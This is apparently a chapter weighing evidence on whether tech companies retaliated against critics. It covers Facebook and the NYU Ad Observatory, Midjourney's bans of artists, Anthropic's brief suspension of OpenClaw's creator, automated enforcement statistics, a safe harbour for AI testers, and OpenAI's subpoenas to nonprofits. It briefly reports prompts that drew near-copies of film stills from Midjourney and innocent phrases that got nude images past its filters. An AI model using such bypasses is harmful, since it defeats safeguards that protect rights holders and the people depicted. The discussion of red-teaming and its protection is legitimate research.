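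Even the divided table can mislead, because it includes only accounts that the company had already noticed. If an automated filter flagged all 400, the comparison is fair. But if a manager had read Daniel's article and asked staff to look into him, he would be in the table because of his criticism, and the equal closure rates would hide that. The record would therefore have to show how each case began and who began it, as well as the date, any warning, and any request for approval. The reason someone opened Daniel's file might be the most useful evidence in his case.

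## Suspended accounts of researchers and developers

Outsiders seldom learn who first looked into an account, or why. They have to judge a suspension by what the company says afterwards, its rules at the time, and how it treated other users. Facebook's suspension of New York University researchers in 2021 is unusual because a government official publicly corrected the company's explanation within two days.

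### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

NYU's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook using Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts. It also cut off their API access and disabled the project's apps and pages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Facebook accused the researchers of scraping, the automated collection of data from a website, which its terms forbid. Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021) quotes Facebook's complaint that the project used "unauthorized means to access and collect data". The researchers called the move disgraceful.

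The dispute was already more than nine months old. Facebook had written to the project the previous October, telling it to stop and giving it 45 days to comply with the company's privacy terms, according to a Facebook blog post recounted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group. That early warning helps Facebook's case, because the company cannot have invented the objection in August in response to a recent finding. The delay is harder to interpret, since the 45 days ran out by mid-December at the latest and Facebook left the accounts alone for another seven months. That is a long time to tolerate a serious threat to privacy, but not unusual for a dispute between lawyers.

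Facebook also said it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* traces the order to a 2012 settlement over claims that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. The FTC tightened the order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. If the order had required the suspensions, Facebook's motives would hardly have mattered.

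The order did not require the suspensions. Facebook soon told Wired that the researchers had broken privacy terms it wrote in response to the order, not the order itself. On 5 August Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) called the earlier suggestion that the order required the suspensions inaccurate, and said the order let Facebook make exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". He complained that Facebook had not told the FTC it would cite the order, although Facebook's general counsel had promised timely communication the week before. He also hoped that the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". A day later, lawmakers asked Facebook in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2021) which sections of the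 order compelled it to act.

Levine raised the possibility of pretext but did not find any, and said it was not the FTC's role to settle the dispute. Facebook's correction is evidence against the company, though weaker than it looks. Facebook accused the researchers of scraping throughout the dispute and withdrew only the claim that the government had left it no choice. The correction therefore shows that Facebook could have made an exception and decided not to. An honest privacy team might have made the same decision, especially since the Cambridge Analytica affair had begun with an academic's app.

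Facebook may also have wanted to stop the project because of what the researchers might publish next. That would be suppression of research, and it would count as retaliation only if something they had already reported helped cause it. Suppression and retaliation are hard to tell apart, since a company usually fears the next report because of the last one. The best evidence would be how Facebook treated marketing firms that collected ads the same way but published no criticism. If it knew about such firms and left them alone, the privacy explanation would be doubtful.

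### Midjourney and Reid Southen

In December 2023 Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, released a test version of its sixth model. Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Matrix Resurrections* and other films, found that it could produce near copies of film stills from short prompts, and he posted examples on X. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted his image history the same day, and called this retaliation.

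Marcus and Southen then tested the model together. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, they report finding hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games, many from prompts that named neither the film nor the character. The one-word prompt "screencap" produced images very like film frames. They also report that Midjourney banned Southen again each time he opened a new account to continue, and kept his subscription fees.

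Midjourney could do all of this under its existing terms. Heidorn's *Full History of the Midjourney Terms of Service* reproduces the August 2022 version, which allowed the company to ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", limited each person to one account, and ruled out a refund for the current payment period. The terms also included a warning that the images "may be unintentionally similar to copyright protected material", which is roughly what Southen had shown.

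Midjourney then changed its terms. Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services, records a new ban on infringing other people's rights, enforceable by legal action or permanent exclusion, in *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*. The terms had previously mentioned legal action only where an infringement cost Midjourney money. The archive's guide for contributors, *Memo copywriting*, dates the change to 23 December 2023. Southen said the change came within 48 hours of his reports.

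Some coverage overstated the change. The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) presented the threat in its title as a response to the complaints, but almost the same sentence was already in the 2022 terms. Midjourney was also already editing the document that week. Open Terms Archive notes a revision on 21 December over subscriptions and free trials. Still, the rule on infringement was probably a reaction to the widely shared demonstration of infringement days earlier. Any company lawyer who saw those images would have wanted such a rule, whoever had posted them, so it is better evidence that Midjourney was worried about the images than that it was angry with Southen.

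The new clause forbids users to "try to violate" intellectual property rights. A tester who types "screencap" hoping for a film frame, so that he can publish the comparison, has arguably done that, while an ordinary customer who types the same word and gets a film frame has not. Marcus and Southen objected that the clause could discourage red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for faults).

The later bans add little to the case for retaliation. Southen had opened new accounts after Midjourney banned him, and most online services would close such accounts whatever the reason for the first ban. The first ban still needs explaining, but Midjourney had not publicly given a reason for it, so critics had no stated reason to challenge as a pretext.

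In Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, Southen said that other people were posting images of other companies' characters, but "they chose to ban me specifically because I was critical". The Decoder's article reproduces near copies posted by two other users, Vitor de Lucca and Ammaar Reshi, and one that its own writer made, but it reports a ban only for Southen. A few emails would establish whether the others kept their accounts. If they did, they come close to the comparison that is usually missing, someone who published an equally revealing image without attacking the company. The match would still be imperfect, because Southen posted a great many examples and may have attracted attention for that reason.

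Midjourney had done something similar before and did so again soon afterwards. In 2023 it banned a satirist named Brown who had made realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives. Futurism notes that the ban came only after he posted them on Reddit. Early in 2024 Tim Boucher found that innocent phrases such as "beach party" could get nude images past the filters. According to the Daily Dot, he says Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about his discovery appeared. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned from Platform* reports that the company gave him no reason.

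All three men lost their accounts after publicly embarrassing Midjourney. Each had also made pictures it had grounds to object to, and its moderators may have learned of the pictures from the publicity. It seems more likely than not that Southen's criticism contributed to his first ban, because the ban came the same day and he had broken no obvious rule. Much of the evidence comes from Southen and his co-author, though, and information about the other users could still overturn this conclusion.

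### Anthropic and Peter Steinberger

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a hobby. It is an AI assistant that carries out tasks for its user and can run on several companies' models. He joined OpenAI in February 2026.

In early April, Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw and similar tools. They now had to pay by usage, which could cost up to fifty times as much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announced the change. According to The Decoder, the reason was that agents can run without a break, which strains flat-rate pricing. heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* reports that Steinberger and a colleague, Dave Morin, had tried to talk Anthropic out of it. When they failed, Steinberger called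 the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

Early on Friday 10 April, OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, posted a photograph of a notice from Anthropic, which had suspended his Claude account over "suspicious" activity. He wrote that it would be harder in future to make sure OpenClaw worked with Anthropic's models. The post spread quickly and drew hundreds of comments, many of them conspiracy theories about his job at OpenAI. An Anthropic engineer also replied. Steinberger had his account back within a few hours, according to AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026).

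When several people asked why an OpenAI employee was using Claude, Steinberger said he used it only for testing, so that updates to OpenClaw would not break it for people who ran it on Claude. Reece (2026) reports this answer in *Peter Steinberger temporarily blocked from Claude* and suggests two explanations, that Anthropic is generally less open than its rivals and that it is short of computing power and favours profitable users. Both fit the pricing change better than the suspension, since suspending one tester's account saves hardly any computing power.

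### Automated enforcement and vague notices

A company with millions of users cannot have its staff read every conversation, so it leaves most of the monitoring to software. Anthropic describes its system in the *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), a filing required by European law. While a user talks to Claude, several *classifiers* also run, each of them another Claude model that Anthropic has prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation. Separate software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

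The company then decides how to respond to these signals. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes warnings and bans. For API customers, warnings depend on how much violating traffic the whole account has produced. The grounds for a ban include repeated violations, opening an account from an unsupported country, and any breach of the terms of service. A banned user can appeal by submitting a form that asks the safeguards team to reconsider.

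Even an accurate filter will flag many innocent users if most users are innocent. Suppose a company has 50 million users, 1 per cent of whom (500,000) break its rules. If its filter flags 90 per cent of the offenders and 0.2 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 450,000 offenders and 99,000 innocent users, so about 18 per cent of the users it flags will have done nothing wrong.

People who test models for faults will be wrongly suspended more often than other users, because their traffic looks like abuse. They ask for forbidden things to see whether the model refuses, repeat a question hundreds of times with small changes, and write software to do it for them. If a filter wrongly flags 20 per cent of testers and 0.2 per cent of other innocent users, testers lose their accounts at a hundred times the rate. Some testers also criticise the company publicly, so critics could lose access far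 more often than other customers even if nobody at the company had read anything they wrote.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep suspension notices vague, because a spammer who learns which signal gave him away will change it and come back. But a manager who wanted to punish a critic could send the same notice, since "suspicious activity" could describe a stolen password, hacking by a hostile government or a critic's blog posts. A vague notice is about as likely in a case of retaliation as in ordinary enforcement (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is little evidence of either. Vagueness also protects the company from being caught changing its reason later, since it never gave a definite one.

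One remedy would be to withhold the details from the user but record them for an independent reviewer, including whether a classifier or an employee first flagged the account. If someone had searched for the account by name, any signals found later would be much weaker evidence, because almost any heavy user will have some.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 editions.

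| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans on appeal in the second half of 2024 (4 per cent of appeals), 1,700 in the second half of 2025 (3 per cent) and 42,000 in the first half of 2026 (11 per cent). Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about twenty-five-fold. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have begun to judge appeals more generously; the totals are consistent with either explanation.

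The figures also leave a very wide range for the number of mistaken bans. At least some of the 42,000 people who won their appeals in early 2026 had presumably done nothing wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, around 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is probably much too high, because spammers with thousands of accounts rarely appeal and innocent customers have good reason to. But some innocent people give up or open another account.

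Steinberger's suspension in April 2026 fell in that half-year, when Anthropic reversed an average of about 230 bans a day. A mistaken suspension that the company soon reversed was therefore fairly ordinary, although this one drew more public attention than most. The totals don't separate critics from other users, so they can't show whether critics fared worse.

Other companies offer less recourse, or a different kind. OpenAI added a way to appeal account suspensions in November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive. Midjourney's terms contain no special procedure for contesting a ban, only a general dispute process that ends in arbitration.

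### Why Steinberger lost and regained his account

An automated error explains most of what we know about Steinberger's suspension. He was testing an agent, which can send requests in odd bursts, and Anthropic had just begun to block tools like his from its subscriptions. The generic notice and quick reversal are also consistent with an automated error.

The pricing change provoked Steinberger's criticism and gave Anthropic a new reason to look for OpenClaw traffic. Anyone testing OpenClaw on Claude that week ran a higher risk of suspension, including people who had no opinion about the price. The suspension looks bad for Anthropic because it came within a week of a very public quarrel, but that timing would be weak evidence of motive even if Steinberger had seldom criticised anyone before.

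Competition is a weaker explanation. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access in 2025 and might have objected to an OpenAI employee on the same grounds. But it restored his account a few hours later, while he still worked at OpenAI.

Google's treatment of OpenClaw users makes the innocent explanation more plausible. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, paying users of Google's coding tool Antigravity complain that the company banned them without warning for connecting it to OpenClaw. One says he never tried OpenClaw and lost access over a similar tool, OpenCode. The users asked Google to slow heavy users down instead of banning them. These were ordinary customers, and nothing suggests that Google knew or cared what they thought of it. A large AI company will evidently suspend people over this kind of traffic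 without holding a grudge against them.

The comparison is limited because Google has its own rules and filters, and its users were complaining of permanent bans, while Steinberger's lasted hours. Anthropic customers who tested OpenClaw in the same way that week would be a much better comparison. If dozens of them received the same notice, there would be very little reason to think Steinberger's ban was punishment.

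The quick reversal is weak evidence about the motive for the suspension, because a company under public pressure tends to back down whatever its motive was. Many people still took it as proof, either that the suspension had been a mistake or that Anthropic had been caught retaliating. Suppose that after a viral complaint companies undo 95 per cent of mistaken suspensions within a day, and 60 per cent of punitive ones. The likelihood ratio for punishment over mistake is then 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Someone who began at even odds should lower the probability of punishment from 50 per cent to about 39 per cent.

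A reversal before anyone had complained in public would be much stronger evidence of a mistake. If companies quickly reverse 30 per cent of mistaken suspensions unprompted but only 3 per cent of punitive ones, the ratio is 1/10, and the same person should lower their estimate of the chance of retaliation from 50 per cent to 9. These figures are invented, but the difference between reversals before and after publicity is real. Publicity makes a punitive suspension harder to keep in place, so guilty and innocent companies behave alike.

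The episode shows that an audience helps in getting an account restored. Steinberger recovered his within hours, after hundreds of people had commented on his post. A graduate student with forty followers would have had to fill in the appeal form, and in early 2026 about one appeal in nine succeeded. Many of the rejected appeals may have deserved rejection, but a researcher deciding whether to run a risky test can't be sure that hers would succeed.

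Error is by far the most likely explanation for Steinberger's suspension. A log entry of someone looking him up before his account was flagged would change that.

### A safe harbour for testers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, including Southen, argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rules meant to stop misuse also deter people who test models in the public interest. They asked AI companies for a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly, and a technical commitment not to close their accounts for it. A company could keep the technical commitment by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent and independent appeal.

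Levine had told Facebook much the same in 2021, when he pointed out that it could make exceptions for good-faith research. Software companies had also long made similar promises to security researchers.

Companies object that abusers would use the exemption. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can call himself a researcher, and his prompts may be identical to a real tester's. Exempt accounts would also be worth stealing. The objection is serious for any scheme that switches off the filters for whoever asks. It has little force against the legal promise, which leaves every filter running and protects nobody who acts in bad faith. It also doesn't defeat the independent appeal, because the company could still suspend an account first and would only have to justify the suspension afterwards. The objection does apply to vetting in advance, where its strength depends on how careful the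 vetting is and how much an approved account may do.

Such a scheme would have worked differently in each of the three cases. The NYU researchers were known to Facebook and had been arguing with it for months, so a reviewer could have asked directly whether their tool exposed anyone's private data. Southen discovered the near copies almost by accident and had no reason to register beforehand, so only the appeal could have helped him. Steinberger was checking software for his users, and it is doubtful whether that counts as safety research.

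Vetting testers in advance would also make motives easier to judge. A company that suspends a registered tester can't easily say it mistook her for an attacker, since it already knew who she was and what she planned to do.

Companies' current programs fall short of the proposal. Anthropic runs private bug bounties that pay people for finding weaknesses in its models as well as ordinary security holes. It also has an address where any user can report safety problems, including ways around the safeguards. But the company chooses who takes part in a private bounty, and a reporting address doesn't help someone whose account the filters have already closed.

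Midjourney has changed its rules less. RightsTech's *Midjourney bets it can beat the copyright police* (2024) notes that the company replaced some of the jokes in its terms with more lawyerly language in March 2024. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, still allow it to ban anyone for any reason, keep the infringement rule of December 2023 and make no exception for testing. A researcher who repeated Southen's experiment today would arguably break a written rule that did not exist when Southen first posted his results.

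## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics in 2025

A company in a lawsuit can demand documents even from people who have never used its products, and whom it therefore couldn't suspend. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plan. It suggested that they had some connection to Musk. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the nonprofits called the demands overly broad and thought they looked like legal intimidation.

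### How a non-party subpoena works

During discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side can require the other to hand over documents. A non-party subpoena extends this power to people outside the lawsuit. A lawyer for either side can sign one and have it delivered without a judge's prior approval, and a court can hold a recipient who ignores it in contempt.

The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. An overbroad subpoena therefore costs little to send and may never reach a judge, but the recipient usually needs a lawyer even to object.

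If the dispute reaches a judge, the documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to what the case needs. Judges consider how important the documents are, who else could supply them, what each side can afford, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In another suit involving Musk's companies, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) applied these tests when OpenAI sought Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails, and ordered their production "to the extent they relate to the claims and defenses at issue". Non-parties have extra protection, because a lawyer who subpoenas them must take reasonable steps to spare them undue burden or expense.

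Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment, because a judge who enforces a subpoena is exercising government power. Forcing a group to reveal its donors and internal plans can frighten people away from it. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a litigant who wants this information may have to show that it is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

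### The lawsuit and the recipients

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court two months later. He was trying to stop OpenAI from turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" that used the courts, regulators, the press and a sham $97.4 billion bid for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). CTV News reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face these claims.

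The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask outsiders about Musk. If he was secretly paying groups to attack OpenAI, the payments could be part of the campaign the company was suing him over.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for the group and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On 19 August a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston was travelling, so he received two subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the group. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), received a subpoena the same month, and the institute received its own on 2 October. Field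 also names the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) as recipients.

OpenAI asked these groups about links to Musk, and asked many of them for the names of all their funders and every document they had about its restructuring. It reportedly demanded LASST's communications about the California bills SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion. It also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, the bill on AI safety and whistleblowing, which was still under negotiation.

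### OpenAI's reasons

Calvin described his subpoena publicly on 10 October 2025, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces Kwon's statements at length. Kwon wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk. (Encode had filed an amicus brief, a legal argument submitted by someone who is not a party to the case.) Kwon also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety group's decision to side with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on".

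Kwon added in a later post that several other organisations, some of them new, had campaigned alongside Musk against the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He said the subpoenas were routine and were not accusations, and that a group without relevant information could simply say so.

OpenAI had some grounds for suspecting hidden allies. It had learned that Musk had discussed financing for the bid with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. OpenAI's counterclaims also allege that in spring 2023 Musk backed a six-month moratorium on more advanced AI and demanded OpenAI's internal documents as a worried former donor, without mentioning that he had just incorporated xAI. The open letter calling for the moratorium came from FLI, to which Musk had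 given $10 million in 2015, so it would have been careless for OpenAI's lawyers not to ask FLI about him.

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta as well as small nonprofits. The Meta subpoena came in June, and OpenAI went to court after Meta objected in July. Meta's complaints were similar to those the nonprofits later made. Rogelberg (2025) quotes Meta's argument that any messages it had exchanged with the bidders had little relevance and that OpenAI should get them from the bidders.

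Even on Kwon's account, criticism helped cause the subpoenas, since OpenAI chose groups that had opposed the restructuring. But OpenAI may have treated their criticism only as a possible sign of Musk's influence. Police who question a man because he publicly threatened the victim are not punishing him for the threat. The subpoenas would be similar if they requested only what OpenAI needed to investigate Musk's influence, so their scope is the best public evidence of their purpose.

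### The recipients' answer

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston pointed out that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty" to fund it. Both men objected more to the subpoenas' other demands than to the question about Musk. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked about Musk, he would have replied "man I wish". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

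A lawyer can reasonably want more than an informal denial, and OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. But some of OpenAI's suspicions were flimsy. OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk because the chair of CANI lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that the elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

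Opposition to the restructuring was also weak evidence of a link to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to Kwon that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the plan. So a safety group would probably have opposed it even without Musk's money.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, had since campaigned against the restructuring with several of the subpoena recipients. He wrote that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed amicus briefs. He said all four groups had campaigned against the restructuring and had also criticised Musk. Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief as well, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her soon. But she is a poor comparison, because nobody would suspect a state official of being a front for Musk.

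The recipients also found the timing suspicious. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes a post in which Johnston suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to bury his group in paperwork. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to approve the restructuring. Encode's subpoena came before the legislature had finished with SB 53. But OpenAI had filed its counterclaims in the lawsuit in April, and discovery had closed by the time Kwon posted in October, so its lawyers would probably have been sending subpoenas that summer whatever was happening in Sacramento. The timing is therefore little evidence either way.

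### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the requests to Encode so that people could "judge for themselves".

| Request | What OpenAI wanted from Encode | Would a search for Musk's influence need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in forming Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg over OpenAI | Yes for Musk, less clearly for the others |
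| 3 | Communications with the same people about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes for Musk, less clearly for the others |
| 4 | Documents on money from Musk, given directly or indirectly | Yes |
| 5 | A record of all funders, with amounts and dates | Arguably |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53, including any coordination with Musk | Only the part about Musk |
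| 8 | Documents on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Everything on Musk's bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Only if Encode had a part in one |

It was fair for OpenAI to ask about Musk's money and his part in the open letter. Asking about Encode's origins was unlikely to reveal a link to him, since Sneha Revanur started the organisation in 2020, when she was 15, but the question was easy to answer and so did little harm.

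Musk's talks with Zuckerberg justify including Meta in requests 2 and 3. Including FLI is harder to justify, even though Musk once donated to it. Two AI safety groups that care about the same laws are likely to write to each other often, and request 3 covered anything they had written about OpenAI, whether or not it mentioned Musk.

OpenAI's demand for the names of all funders was easier to defend than the critics acknowledged. Musk could have sent money through an intermediary, and a complete list would let a lawyer check for that. OpenAI also asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funders, and a spreadsheet might have met that request. But it could have limited the request to large donors, or agreed that only its outside lawyers would see the names.

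O'Leary, however, described a broader aim, which was to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors. This explains the demand for every donor better than a search for Musk does, but it has less to do with the lawsuit, which therefore does less to justify the demand. Page argued that nobody has a general legal right to learn who funds their critics, and that Musk was an exception only because of the counterclaims.

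Request 6, about governance, is harder to defend. OpenAI already had its own governance records, and Encode's documents on the subject would mostly have been campaign material, such as drafts, plans and conversations with former OpenAI employees. Requests 2 and 3 already covered Encode's dealings with Musk over OpenAI, so request 6 mainly added documents unrelated to him.

The SB 53 request has the same fault. OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentioned coordination with Musk only as part of what that included. Whoever drafted the request had evidently thought of the narrower question about Musk but asked for more. SB 53 would also have been an odd way for Musk to attack OpenAI, because it would presumably have bound xAI too.

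The rest of those documents would clearly have been useful to OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had written to the governor's office while the bill was being negotiated. It wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI from key requirements. Kwon said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. But even if OpenAI wanted only amendments, it would have benefited from reading the other side's messages to legislators.

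Kwon answered that "all" was standard language, which lawyers for the two sides then negotiate to narrow. He accused his critics of focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of others that showed OpenAI's real concern. Most of the requests do mention Musk, but even without "all," request 7 would still cover documents about a state bill, which was not the subject of the lawsuit.

Documents about the bid were at least connected to the counterclaims. But an AI policy group was unlikely to have many of them, and The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025) reports that Musk's lawyers said he and xAI had already handed theirs over.

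OpenAI also had a more direct way to learn about Musk's dealings with the groups, through his own emails. In July, a magistrate judge held him responsible for producing his business emails from across his companies, according to *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). OpenAI may not have trusted him to search them thoroughly. That would justify asking the groups for their correspondence with him, but not for their lobbying files.

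### Overreach as a lawyer's habit

Lawyers often ask for more than they need because they expect the other side to object and bargain. OpenAI has overreached in other disputes. In a copyright case, a judge refused its request for a "broad swath" of material from the authors' separate case against Meta, saying he struggled to understand why OpenAI needed it (Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*). In the New York Times case, SDNY Blog reports, a court rejected OpenAI and Microsoft's discovery motion for lack of relevance. OpenAI's opponents also make broad requests. In December 2025, OpenAI argued that an order to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs was "irreconcilable" with proportionality (OpenAI, 2025).

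The Meta subpoena also supports this explanation. OpenAI sought Meta's communications about the restructuring as well as the bid, so the governance request sent to Encode looks more like a stock paragraph than something written for small critics. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had also urged California's attorney general to block the restructuring.

Habit may also explain why OpenAI subpoenaed people personally as well as their organisations. In the New York Times case, OpenAI had argued that it could not produce its employees' messages on X because it did not control them. A lawyer who expected Encode to use the same argument would subpoena Calvin too. Kwon's account makes the sheriff's deputy who interrupted Calvin's dinner seem less menacing. He said that the law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had called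 ahead. Musk's side was at least as persistent in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the case in which Calvin was subpoenaed. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve a former OpenAI executive in person.

Timothy Lee, who said he had covered such cases for 20 years, had still never heard of a company behaving as OpenAI did in subpoenaing the nonprofits. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them closely. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might be appropriate in litigation between giants like X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

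An overly broad request is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a bad motive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80 per cent of ordinary subpoenas in large lawsuits ask for too much, as do 95 per cent of those a company sends partly because of criticism. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. A demand for lobbying files on a bill outside the lawsuit should be much rarer. If such a demand appears in 5 per cent of ordinary subpoenas to advocacy groups and 25 per cent of those sent partly because of criticism, the ratio is 5. Lawyers' habit of asking for too much explains an oversized request on the lawsuit's own subject better than it explains a request on another subject.

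The questions to LASST about SB 1047 and AB 501 fit the same pattern, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because the same lawyers may have drafted all the subpoenas from one template. AB 501 concerned the restructuring itself, and Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so there was some reason to ask whether he had worked with LASST on that bill.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the Encode subpoena on the day Calvin described it. He wrote, "This doesn't seem great," and said that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but said that OpenAI couldn't do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He blamed the misuse of power on many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which sounds more like poor supervision than a deliberate plan. Achiam was speaking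 for himself and did not claim to know why the company had sent the subpoenas, so his post shows that they troubled even a loyal insider but is not evidence of motive.

Mixed motives seem the most likely explanation for Encode's subpoena. OpenAI probably did suspect Musk, and someone working for it probably also wanted to see what its opponents were doing. If so, the subpoena was partly retaliation, even if nobody meant to frighten Encode, because OpenAI burdened the group over its advocacy. Carelessness by the lawyers remains a serious alternative explanation. The case for retaliation is weaker for The Midas Project, whose subpoena did not mention a bill. Correspondence between OpenAI and its outside lawyers might settle the matter, but attorney-client privilege probably protects it, so even another lawsuit might not reveal it.

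### The court's ruling and the verdict

A magistrate judge had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it. In August 2025, according to Field, the court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On 29 August the judge blocked further discovery on the bid, and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, until later in the case (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

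The August ruling that Koenig describes concerned the bid and Meta, and critics made too much of it. thezvi told Kwon that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going far beyond a search for Encode's ties to competitors. In July, a judge had briefly criticized both sides in what the headline in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* calls an "over-litigated" suit. Still, the August ruling overlapped with Encode's subpoena, which also asked about the bid and Meta. If OpenAI repeated those questions in the subpoena that FLI received five weeks after the ruling, it was requesting material that the court had just told it to wait for.

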